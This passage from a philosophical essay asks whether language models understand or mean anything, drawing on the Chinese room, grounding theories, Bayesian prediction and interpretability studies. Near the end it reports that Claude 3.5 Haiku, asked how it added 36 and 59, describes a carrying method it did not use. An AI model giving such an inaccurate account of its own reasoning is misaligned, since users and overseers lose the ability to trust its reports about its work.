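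But Searle doesn't identify that power, and a variant of the example makes the conclusion harder to accept. Suppose surgeons replaced someone's neurons one at a time with devices that responded in exactly the same way. The person would go on talking normally, and there is no obvious point at which their words would stop meaning anything. David Chalmers parodies Searle's broader argument by reasoning that recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Running a program, like baking a cake, is a physical process, and it can have powers that the text describing it lacks.

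### A Bayesian rulebook

A Bayesian predictor could replace Schank's rules. The rulebook would then be an enormous list of weights. The operator would turn each Chinese character into numbers, multiply and add for a very long time, and roll dice to pick the next character from the resulting probabilities.

None of Searle's premises would change if the program used Bayes' rule, because he allows "any formal program you like" and Bayes' rule is formal. The operator could do the earlier calculation about biology and fitness documents with the hypotheses labelled A and B, and learn nothing about fitness. So Bayes' rule gives neither supporters nor critics of Searle's argument a new reason to reject it.

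Replacing Schank's rules with a language model's weights changes where the rulebook comes from. Schank's team wrote its rules by hand, whereas the weights come from training on text written by people who have seen and eaten hamburgers. Searle's thought experiment ignores the rules' origin, but on several theories of meaning it matters most.

If the operator runs the transformer from the test case, some of the numbers on the scratch paper encode the position of the wheel. Searle would say that these numbers are about nothing until someone outside interprets them, since observers could also choose to treat the stomach as processing information. But when Ehrlich and colleagues swapped encoded belief states, the forecasts changed almost exactly as the new states implied, and an observer can't produce that result by choosing a convenient interpretation. Searle could accept that the numbers have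 this definite role in the calculation, but he would still deny that the role gives them meaning.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, argues that the rulebook in Searle's Chinese room refutes his premise that syntax isn't enough for meaning. A Chinese speaker can ask for the product of any two numbers, and a finite book can't list all the answers, so it must contain a general method. Where answers can be right or wrong, Choi defines meaning as the selection and ordering of operations that produces the right ones, and on that definition syntax is enough for meaning.

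Choi is right that the book can't be a list. But the conclusion depends on a definition that Searle would reject. Searle's example is a computer that answers "2 plus 2 equals?" with "4". It has a general method for adding, but in Searle's view it doesn't know that "4" means 4.

### Symbol grounding

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a related problem, the symbol grounding problem, which is to explain how symbols could be meaningful to the system that uses them. This problem doesn't depend on what understanding is. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains that the symbols in a book aren't meaningful to the book itself, because their meaning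 comes from readers.

Unlike Searle, Harnad was hopeful and proposed a solution. As *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes it, the system would first need sensory representations that let it distinguish and identify things. These would ground a basic set of symbols, which the system could combine to build the rest. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes could learn the word "zebra" from the description "striped horse".

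Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models face the same problem with vectors in place of symbols. They also think that Harnad's solution is incomplete. It connects the word "dog" to a sensory image of a dog, but the image is one more representation, and something still has to connect it to dogs. They call this missing connection referential grounding, and distinguish it from four other things that researchers call grounding:

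- Sensorimotor: links between a word and representations of sights, sounds or movements.
- Relational: links between a word and other words, such as "bachelor" and "unmarried".
- Communicative: the work speakers do to make sure they are talking about the same thing.
- Epistemic: links between words and a store of facts, such as a medical database.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that the problem is still unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind. The kind of grounding matters in practice because engineers often say they have "grounded" a model when they have connected it to a database. The connection may make the model's answers more accurate, but it only gives the model more symbols.

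### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models in 2020. In their story, two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages by underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the statistical patterns in the messages, though it has never seen the things they describe. It then cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and argue that nobody could learn this relation from the expressions alone.

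Bender and Koller expected the octopus to give itself away when asked about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly. The comparison is a little unfair to Bender and Koller, because the octopus has heard only two people's messages, while the models have been trained on engineering textbooks. Still, the prediction is a poor guide to what language models can do. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore drop it and suppose that the islanders might never notice the difference. Even then, the octopus's "coconut" seems to mean something only to the islanders.

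One reply is that text carries information about the world, since people write about rain, for example, partly because it rains. In a 2026 summary of their final position, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add that people learn about quarks and ancient cities just as indirectly, through books, instruments and other people's reports. They admit that language models, unlike people, depend completely on such sources. Someone who reads about an ancient city, for example, has seen other cities.

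The reply proves that the octopus has a connection to coconuts, but a connection is not enough for meaning. In a comment on the summary, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that making the causal chain more complicated does not produce understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that models understand anything, and they agree that information alone is not enough.

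Another reply is that meaning lies partly in the relations among words. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear object in the world to refer to. Such words get their meaning from their place in a web of related concepts, and text is full of evidence about that web. The argument is more convincing for "justice" than for "coconut". If the octopus learned every relation among the islanders' words, it would know that coconuts grow on palms and contain milk, but it would know "palm" and "milk" only by their relations to other words.

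The octopus story also assumes a model trained on text alone, and fewer and fewer systems are trained that way. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use "LLM" for models that process images and tool commands as well as text. In terms of the story, the octopus could then see and act as well as read messages. Searle would answer, as he did to the robot reply, that the octopus has only received more symbols.

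Coelho Mollo and Millière partly agree with Searle here. A model that takes in images might learn only patterns among pixels, and attaching a language model to a robot adds nothing if a separate program controls the robot's movements. They see more promise in recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training connects what a robot perceives, what it does and whether it succeeds. They argue that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding, which depends on why training kept the internal states it did.

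### What the belief state is about

Theories of content try to specify the connection between a state or word and what it is about. They disagree about the transformer that learned from the wheel's digits:

| Theory | What determines content | What the encoded belief state is about |
|---|---|---|
| Causal or informational | Whatever reliably causes the state | The wheel's position, but also the recent digits |
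| Teleological | What the state has the function of tracking | Most plausibly the wheel's position |
| Conceptual role | The state's role in the system's inferences | A place in a three-step cycle, whatever produces it |
| Community usage | The history of a word's use among speakers | Nothing, because the state is not a word |
| Interpretation | How people read and assess the state | Nothing until someone interprets it |

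**Causal and informational theories.** The wheel's position causes the digits, and the digits cause the vector, so the vector carries information about both. It is a more reliable guide to the digits, because the network computes it from them and the same digits always produce the same vector. But after the digits 10, the wheel could be in either its first or its second position. A simple causal theory therefore gives no reason to say that the vector is about the wheel instead of the digits.

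The simple theory that a state is about whatever causes it also makes mistakes impossible. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies usually cause a certain neural state in a frog, but bees sometimes cause it too. On this theory the state means "fly or bee", so the frog is never wrong. The same problem arises if the wheel slips after printing 01 and skips its random position. The network's vector is the same as always, so on this theory it correctly represents "in the random position, or has just slipped".

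Causal theories have one advantage, which is that they can distinguish what two identical networks' states are about. A clerk could replace the wheel by repeatedly writing a 0, a 1 and the result of a coin flip. A second transformer trained on the clerk's digits could end up with exactly the same weights as the first. On a causal theory, the first network's states are about a wheel and the second's are about a clerk. No test of the networks' forecasts or vectors could reveal this difference, because it lies in their histories. The Bayesian calculation is also the same for both, with "position of the wheel" replaced by "line in the clerk's routine", so a perfect match with the exact posterior can't settle what the posterior is about.

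**Teleological theories.** To allow for mistakes, many philosophers add that content depends on what a state is supposed to track, which is determined by a history of selection. If the frog's state evolved because it helped frogs catch flies, then it represents flies, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made a mistake. For a neural network, training can take the place of evolution. Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and selection must have favoured the state because carrying this information helped the system succeed.

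The belief state meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second is harder to judge. Log loss rewards the network only for predicting digits. Millière and Buckner cite Patrick Butlin for the view that next-token prediction is the wrong kind of goal to give internal states the function of representing the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that in certain domains prediction may select for states that "track the structure generating the data". Their example is a board-game network of the same kind as Othello-GPT.

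The wheel is a domain of this kind. The network forecasts well because it tracks the wheel's position, so training has favoured states that do this. If the wheel slips, the state is wrong about a definite fact, the wheel's position. This is the best case for saying that the belief state is about the source.

A rival answer is that the state is about the digits to come. The wheel's position and the probabilities of all future digits can each be worked out from the other, so selecting for a network that tracks one also selects for tracking the other. Further training could separate them. If engineers rewarded the network for ringing a bell whenever the wheel was in its random position, success would depend directly on the wheel, and the network's states would have the function of tracking it.

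Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar argument about chatbots, and they consider it their most straightforward. When developers fine-tune a model to be factually accurate, training favours internal states that help it give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. The argument is persuasive to the extent that training rewards true answers. But human raters reward what they believe to be true, so training may also have selected some states for tracking the raters' opinions.

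Another worry is that, on this theory, too many things have content. In a second comment on the summary, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune the states of simple feedback controllers, such as those that hold a temperature steady, to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that these states have content, since they hold that content doesn't require a mind. But their conclusion about language models would then be more modest, because even simple controllers would have states about the world.

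Millière and Buckner describe an experiment that could at least identify mistakes. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. Researchers can check whether its vectors encode the subject as plural, change them to encode a singular, and see whether the verb becomes correct. If it does, the model probably made the error because it misrepresented the subject. Researchers could do the same with the wheel. When the network forecasts badly, they could check whether it has encoded a belief state that the digits don't support, and replace it with the right one. If the forecasts improved, that would be good evidence that the network had misrepresented something, but not that it had misrepresented the wheel rather than the coming digits.

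The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed one of the best-known teleological theories, which covers language as well as minds. In her view, words also have functions, which they acquired because using them in certain ways helped speakers and listeners. Jumbly Grindrod applies this theory to the text that language models produce, and argues that this text can be meaningful because it depends on a language that already exists. On this approach, a model's sentences could be about coconuts even if none of its internal states were.

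On the **conceptual role** view, which Ned Block defended in 1986, a state's content comes from its place in a system of inferences. The wheel network and the clerk network have identical inferences, so their states have the same content. That content must be something more abstract, such as being at the third step of a cycle, rather than "the wheel is in its third position" or "the clerk is about to flip a coin". This view fits what probes and interventions measure, since both examine the relations among a network's states, not their history.

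The drawback is that the state is no longer about any particular thing. The theory also makes content very fragile. If a fault made the random digit a 0 in 60 percent of cases, retraining would alter many of the network's transitions and forecasts, and perhaps the content of every state. Philosophers call this problem holism. Millière and Buckner add that Block required the inferences to link sensory inputs with behaviour. A network that receives digits and produces probabilities meets this requirement only very loosely, if at all.

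**Community usage.** Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to can depend on the word's history rather than on what the speaker knows. A name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that goes back to when someone first gave it. A student who has picked up the name "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle even if everything the student believes about him is false. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that language models' words could refer in the same way, if the models count as part of the linguistic community.

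Kripke held that a speaker must intend to use a name for the same thing as the person they learned it from, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Millière and Buckner describe two proposed solutions. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention, because engineers build it to continue existing patterns of use. Jessica Pepp thinks mechanical repetition can be enough for a word to refer. If Pepp is right, the octopus's "coconut" refers to coconuts.

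But repetition can't explain how a model names something new, such as part of a picture it has just drawn with typed characters. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They suggest that if the most workable explanation of a model's behaviour attributes intentions to it, then it has the intentions that naming requires.

The wheel's digits are not words in any community's language, so this theory gives the belief state no content. This doesn't count against the theory, which is about words, but it shows that a model's words could refer while its internal states were about nothing. If engineers trained the network on people's written reports about the wheel, its word "wheel" could inherit its reference from their use of the word. Whether the vectors behind the word were also about the wheel would be a separate question.

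**Interpretation.** Searle's position implies that the belief state is about nothing until someone interprets it. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, reaches a similar conclusion from the idea that meaning depends on social practices. People decide whether a model's output is correct and answer for what they do with it, while the model makes no commitments that anyone could hold it to. Fenoglio thinks no improvement in a model's abilities could change this, because the model would still lack a position in a social practice. On this view, researchers supply the standard by which the belief state in the wheel example is right or wrong.

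This is a plausible account of who is responsible for a model's statements, but a less plausible account of internal states. A frog that snaps at a bee has made a mistake even though frogs don't criticise one another's judgements. Fenoglio also can't appeal to experiments, because the framework deliberately excludes behaviour as evidence of a social position.

People read meaning into things that have none. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, recall a classic experiment in which people saw pursuit and fear in the movements of simple geometric figures. They warn that a more fluent chatbot may only strengthen this illusion. Interpreting a vector inside a model as a belief state has better support than such impressions, because the interpretation predicts what will happen when researchers alter the vector, and that prediction can turn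 out to be wrong.

The teleological answer seems the most defensible for the wheel, because it explains both why the state helps the network and how the state can be wrong. It is harder to apply to text, because nobody knows all the hidden variables behind what people write. Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models may represent features of the world that match no human concept, because training selects for whatever helps prediction or earns rewards. A model could then use the word "coconut" just as people do while its internal states group things in ways that no language has a word for.

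## What understanding requires

The word "coconut" in a model's output could refer to coconuts even if the model knew almost nothing about them. Similarly, a child who knows English can understand the sentence "The Earth orbits the Sun" without the grasp of gravity needed to understand why it does. Baumberger's *Types of understanding* also distinguishes understanding why something is so from understanding a whole subject, and argues that neither is a form of knowledge.

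Knowledge is easier to acquire than understanding. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) mentions a child who has learned from an adult that faulty wiring caused a fire but can't explain how it did. Understanding also comes in degrees. Someone who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round understands orbits well enough for a school classroom, but not for a seminar in astrophysics. So a claim that a model understands something is incomplete without a standard for how much understanding is enough.

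Mathematicians have applied the distinction to AI. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Someone who learns from a proof checker that a proof is correct knows that the theorem is true but may have no idea why.

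### Four accounts of understanding

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) lists four accounts of what it takes to understand a subject or why something is so. Small transformers have mastered two tasks that can show whether matching the posterior predictive is enough for understanding. One is forecasting flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and the other is forecasting the outputs of a hidden bijection, in which no two inputs share an output.

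On the causal account, understanding something means grasping what depends on what. Someone who understands why a metal bar rusted can say what would have happened in dry air. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues cite the philosopher James Woodward for the view that understanding rests on the ability to answer "What if things had been different?"

A network that matches the exact forecasts can answer some of these questions. If the first output had been 12 instead of 7, the network would rule out 12 for the remaining inputs and allow 7. But if someone changed the rule halfway through so that outputs could repeat, a person who grasped the rule could work out what follows. The network couldn't be told about the change, because its tokens stand only for inputs and outputs, and it would go on giving used outputs almost no probability. Matching guarantees the right response to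 different observations from the same kind of source, but not to interventions in the source, so it doesn't satisfy the causal account.

Another account, which Queloz and Beckmann associate with the philosopher Alison Hills, treats understanding as a cluster of abilities. Someone who understands a procedure can usually carry it out, explain it, predict its results, find mistakes in it and say what would happen if a step changed. The bijection network predicts well. It also detects mistakes in a minimal way, since a repeated output would produce a high log loss. It can't explain anything, because it produces only probabilities for the task's tokens. Matching therefore gives the network one of these abilities and a little of another.

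Whether language models understand depends largely on whether understanding consists of abilities or abilities are only evidence of it. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up stored observations and is right in 83 percent of cases. The other calculates the distance from Newton's laws, ignores air resistance and is right in 76 percent. The lookup table understands falling objects better if understanding consists of test performance, but the formula has the better claim if understanding depends on what is inside the program, because the formula represents how distance depends on time. A lookup table of exact coin forecasts would also win on test performance.

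A third view is that understanding a subject means seeing how its parts fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) quotes Jonathan Kvanvig, who compares this to the coherence of a set of beliefs. Exact Bayesian forecasts are coherent in this sense. For instance, the forecast after a head and then a tail is the same as after a tail and then a head. But the forecasts in the coin lookup table are coherent too, even though its entries have no working connection to one another.

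The encyclopedia also describes Jaegwon Kim's distinction between connections among a person's beliefs and connections in the world. The urn that gains a ball of the drawn colour and the coin of unknown bias lead to the same coherent forecasts, although the connections in the world are different. So a learner that matches these forecasts is coherent, but it may not grasp the connections among its predictions, and those connections may not be the ones in the world.

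Matching gives the strongest support for understanding under the fourth account, which equates understanding with bringing many cases under a rule. After ten steps of the bijection task, more than 670 billion output sequences are possible. The network has far too few weights to store a separate forecast for each one, so it must use a more compact method.

Wei adds that a useful compression has to keep the information an explanation needs. A program that only crosses off used outputs uses an extremely compact method but doesn't record which input went with which output. As long as no input repeats, it could forecast perfectly while discarding all the evidence it had received about the hidden rule.

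Some philosophers think understanding also requires conscious experience. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the Sun is 1.3 million times the size of the Earth and is then shown a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. Seeing the difference in scale may deepen their understanding, or add a kind of understanding that a system without experiences could never have. But Henk de Regt argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Conspiracy theorists, for example, often feel that they understand when they don't. If understanding does require experience, even an exact comparison of forecasts can't show whether a model understands.

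### "It updates, so it understands"

Other Bayesian results go beyond matching, but each leaves at least one of the four accounts unsatisfied.

| Result | What it supports | What it falls short of |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformers match the exact forecasts for new bijections | Compression | Dependence and most of the abilities |
| Replacing an encoded belief state changes the forecast as predicted | A working connection between a state and a forecast | Abilities other than forecasting |
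| A transformer makes the exact predictor's mistakes when its labels are shuffled | Consistent use of a learned structure | The ability to handle new cases |
| Models with a reasoning mode calculate almost exact posteriors from stated numbers | Several abilities, including choosing experiments | Compression, because the prompt supplies the rules |
| More training on a few tasks brings a network closer to the exact predictor for those tasks | Better forecasts on those tasks | Compression, because the network memorises them |

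The shuffled labels are a serious problem for the inference. The exact predictor for the training data updated correctly at every step but never learned the new pattern, even though simple counting would eventually have revealed it. A person who made the same mistake after a thousand examples would not seem to understand the sequences.

The last result in the table is worse still, because in that case a closer match to the exact predictor means less compression. That predictor memorises the training tasks, so a network that approaches it moves away from the general rule.

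Hinton's version of the inference, which starts from skill at predicting text, is stronger. Text covers physics, medicine, law and everyday life, so a model that continues all of it well, including passages unlike any it has seen, must have many of the abilities that people associate with understanding. Those abilities are good evidence of understanding on the ability account and some evidence on the others. But the argument depends only on the range of the abilities, so it would apply equally to a system that acquired them without following Bayes' rule.

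### "Only statistics"

The opposite inference is part of a dispute that was already heated in 2023, when Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer surveyed it. According to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, Mitchell and Krakauer characterised understanding as causal knowledge about concepts, which are internal models of things in the world or of oneself. Many researchers thought that a system trained on correlations between words could not have such knowledge. Keller and Eisenmann quote David Leslie, who concluded that language models only join strings of symbols according to how often they occur together, and so lack any capacity for meaning.

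Millière and Buckner call one form of this reasoning the redescription fallacy. People commit it when they argue that because pretraining rewards a model for predicting tokens, the model does nothing else, and so can't reason or have other sophisticated abilities. Millière and Buckner object that this leaves out the training that follows pretraining, and confuses the goal that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does. Keller and Eisenmann draw a comparison with evolution, which favours survival and reproduction but has produced animals that defend territory and form friendships.

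The objection that a language model does "only Bayesian statistics" repeats the second mistake in different terms. A doctor who revises the probability of a diagnosis exactly as Bayes' rule requires may do so because she knows how the disease damages the liver and which symptoms follow. The Bayesian description is true of her, but it does not settle whether she understands the disease, and it does not settle whether a language model understands either. To rule out understanding, a critic would have to show that only shallow patterns lie behind the model's forecasts, which does not follow from Bayes' rule.

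Sceptics can try to show that from the way models fail. Millière and Buckner describe a sophisticated sceptic who grants that models produce new text, but thinks they do well only on cases similar to their training examples. The sceptic's evidence is that small changes to a familiar problem can make performance collapse. Models that solved advanced mathematics problems have failed on variations of the old question of whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Changes in wording should hardly affect a model that understands weight.

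Keller and Eisenmann discuss a well-known example from 2023. In a standard psychological test, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the test-taker must say what that person thinks is inside. GPT-3.5 answered correctly. Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5 often still answered "chocolate". Later researchers found that many such errors disappeared when the prompt stated that people can see through a transparent bag. They took this to mean that the model could represent beliefs but failed to work out what transparency implies.

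A model can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Queloz and Beckmann cite an experiment in which GPT-2 learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. It did so reliably, but partly by using the names of actors who happened to appear mostly in positive or mostly in negative reviews. Swapping one name for another often reversed the classification.

The usual answer to the sceptic is that human reasoning is brittle too. Millière and Buckner point out that people are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they find its conclusion believable, and that language models show much the same bias. So a few failures don't establish a complete lack of understanding. But the comparison doesn't explain why a model's success should depend so much on familiar wording, if it does.

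A model can also predict text very well and still fail in brittle ways. If most people who write something close to the feathers riddle go on to give the stock answer, a good predictor will give that answer a high probability even when a changed detail makes it false. The sceptic can therefore accept the whole Bayesian account of such a model and still deny that it understands weight.

It is less certain how far the reply applies to current models. GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 are old, and familiarity with the answers can't explain the 2026 proofs of previously unsolved problems. But the systems that produced those proofs could search and check their work, and a system that proves a new theorem can still misread a reworded riddle. The reply is therefore a good reason to withhold the word "understands" on tasks where trivial changes make a model fail, but not on all tasks.

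### Three tiers of understanding

A model's failures and successes are indirect evidence of what goes on inside it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses more direct evidence from experiments on models' internal states. The paper starts from the view that understanding means grasping connections, and distinguishes three tiers of understanding.

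Conceptual understanding connects the different ways one thing can appear. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic looked for such connections in Claude 3 Sonnet, using a second network that rewrote the model's internal vectors as combinations of a few features from a list of millions. One feature became active for the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, in indirect descriptions and in pictures, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about the model's own physical form, the answer was "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature therefore affects the model's output as well as responding to its input.

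The middle tier, which Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, connects concepts into facts and keeps track of facts that change. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game from lists of moves. A single move in Othello can flip discs all over the board, so the list doesn't directly show who holds each square. When researchers withheld every game with a certain opening, a quarter of all possible games, the network still predicted legal moves in them, which memorised games can't explain.

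The first probes that recovered the board were small neural networks, so a sceptic could say that the probes had computed the board themselves. Later researchers used simple linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. These probes recovered every square almost perfectly, and altering the encoded board again changed the predicted moves to match. The moves determine the board, so the exact Bayesian posterior gives one position a probability of 1, and the network encodes that position. However, Millière and Buckner report evidence that the network tracks the board by combining many local rules that sometimes conflict, and near the end of a game it seems to rely less on the board.

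Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 percent.

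When they examined the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats each number as an angle. On a circle with 113 positions, adding two numbers means making one turn and then another, and the count starts again by itself after a full turn. The network scores every possible answer c to the sum a + b roughly by

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where each k is a circle on which the numbers go round k times as fast. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

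One circle barely separates the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 1, the correct answer, 13, scores 1 and its neighbour 14 scores 0.998. With k = 14, the score for 14 falls to 0.71, but 21 scores 0.998. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for 13, 1.90 for 21 and 1.71 for 14, which increases the correct answer's margin over the closest wrong answer from 0.002 to about 0.10. The trained network used five circles.

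The network learned this method, and suddenly improved, only when training penalised large weights as well as minimising log loss on the training examples. The penalty pushed the network towards simpler solutions, and in Bayesian terms it acts as a prior that favours small weights. This is the clearest case in which training replaced a store of examples with a rule.

Queloz and Beckmann describe a 2026 study that found a general mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, so the evidence for such mechanisms is not limited to a one-layer network trained only on sums. When asked which month comes eight months after June, the model converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons for ordinary sums, weekdays and hours. The mechanism works in base 10, although a circle with 12 positions would suit months better.

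These experiments are strong evidence of compression and of working connections. They are much weaker evidence of understanding on the ability account, since the modular-addition network can't explain its method or notice when someone else misuses it. Beckmann and Queloz also admit that having a rule fixed in the weights differs from being able to discover a new rule when a problem requires one. Freeborn (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different definition in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. Under this definition, a system understands something if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, is stably linked to that thing and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often meet this standard but fall short of scientific understanding because they only weakly unify what they have learned.

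### Trust and parallel mechanisms

Queloz and Beckmann argue that whether a model understands matters to its users, because they have to decide when to trust it and can't do that from its results alone. Suppose a doctor asks a model about a puzzling case and receives an unexpected diagnosis. Describing the model as a series of matrix multiplications doesn't help, because that description applies equally to good and bad diagnoses. A score of 95 percent on a medical benchmark helps only a little, because a model can get that score by using shortcuts. The doctor could check the model's record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on the patient's disease, which the doctor is trying to identify.

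The doctor therefore needs to know how the model reached its answer. She needs to know whether the diagnosis would change if the underlying causes were different, whether it would stay the same if the case were worded differently, whether it fits the model's other answers about the course of the disease and its treatment, and whether a general rule produced it. These questions correspond to the four accounts of understanding, and Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who asks them is using the concept of understanding, whatever words they prefer. The same applies to a doctor who calls the model a statistical device and then tries to separate trustworthy statistics from untrustworthy ones.

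Researchers at Anthropic answered one such question about Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests, and asked the model what other symptom to check for. Its top answer was visual disturbances. The researchers traced which internal features activated which others, and found that the symptoms activated a feature for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which then activated features for other symptoms of the disease. When they suppressed the preeclampsia feature, the top answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. For this prompt, the model evidently used a representation of the disease to reach its answer, instead of going directly from the words in the prompt to the words in the answer.

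Usually, however, a model has several mechanisms for a task, and they differ in quality. Queloz and Beckmann call this polyphony. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one mechanism that estimates the sum at about 92 and another that works out that it ends in 5, which together give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the carrying method taught in schools, which it did not use. A person's ability to explain a method is decent evidence that they use it, but in the model, explaining addition and doing it seem to depend on separate mechanisms.

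A language model can also have a reliable mechanism for a task and still give the wrong answer, because less reliable mechanisms compete with it. One group of researchers found a circuit in a language model that correctly judges whether an argument is valid from its form alone. Other mechanisms, which respond to whether the statements are plausible, often outweigh this circuit, so the model rejects valid arguments with implausible premises. In another study, language models failed to balance parentheses, but strengthening their reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 percent.

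A failure can't show that a model lacks a good mechanism. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes in Manhattan. It nearly always predicted legal turns, but it did badly when they forced detours, and its moves implied streets that don't exist. They concluded that it had not learned the map. Beckmann, Queloz and André Freitas have since recovered an accurate map from the network's internal vectors, and traced the errors to the step that locates the taxi on that map. The network still navigates badly, but an engineer repairing it would now know which part to work on.

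A yes-or-no answer to whether a model understands hides these differences. Queloz and Beckmann propose that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if it contains a sound mechanism, the case activates that mechanism correctly, and the mechanism controls the answer. The mechanism may be a combination of rough methods, as in the sum, and it need not be the same one every time. In twenty searches of GPT-2, researchers found several circuits with little overlap that could each perform the same task. On this account, understanding varies in depth, meaning how accurate and general the mechanisms are, and in hold, meaning how reliably they control what the model does.

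One objection is that this definition is too easy to satisfy. A pocket calculator contains a general and accurate mechanism for addition, which every sum activates and which controls the answer. By the proposed definition, or at least by its reasoning, the calculator understands addition, and few people would accept that. People also trust calculators, thermometers and pregnancy tests without asking what they understand. The doctor needs a mechanism that responds to the causes of the disease, and a critic can describe that need in full without the word "understanding".

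Queloz and Beckmann could reply that they are deliberately defending a new concept of understanding, adapted to machines, and that a calculator's understanding covers almost nothing. This reply is consistent, but it weakens their conclusion. Their argument succeeds against anyone who thinks a model's internal workings are irrelevant to trust, but is less successful against a critic who accepts the distinction between sound and unsound mechanisms and reserves "understanding" for something more, such as belief, the ability to explain, or experience.

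In practice, doctors can't inspect circuits, and most of the detailed evidence comes from models far smaller than the best ones. Queloz and Beckmann accept both limitations and suggest behavioural tests in the meantime. A user can try the model on unfamiliar cases, change details that shouldn't affect its answer, and change details that should. With the pregnant patient, the doctor could reorder the symptoms and see whether the diagnosis stays the same, then make the blood pressure normal and see whether the diagnosis changes.
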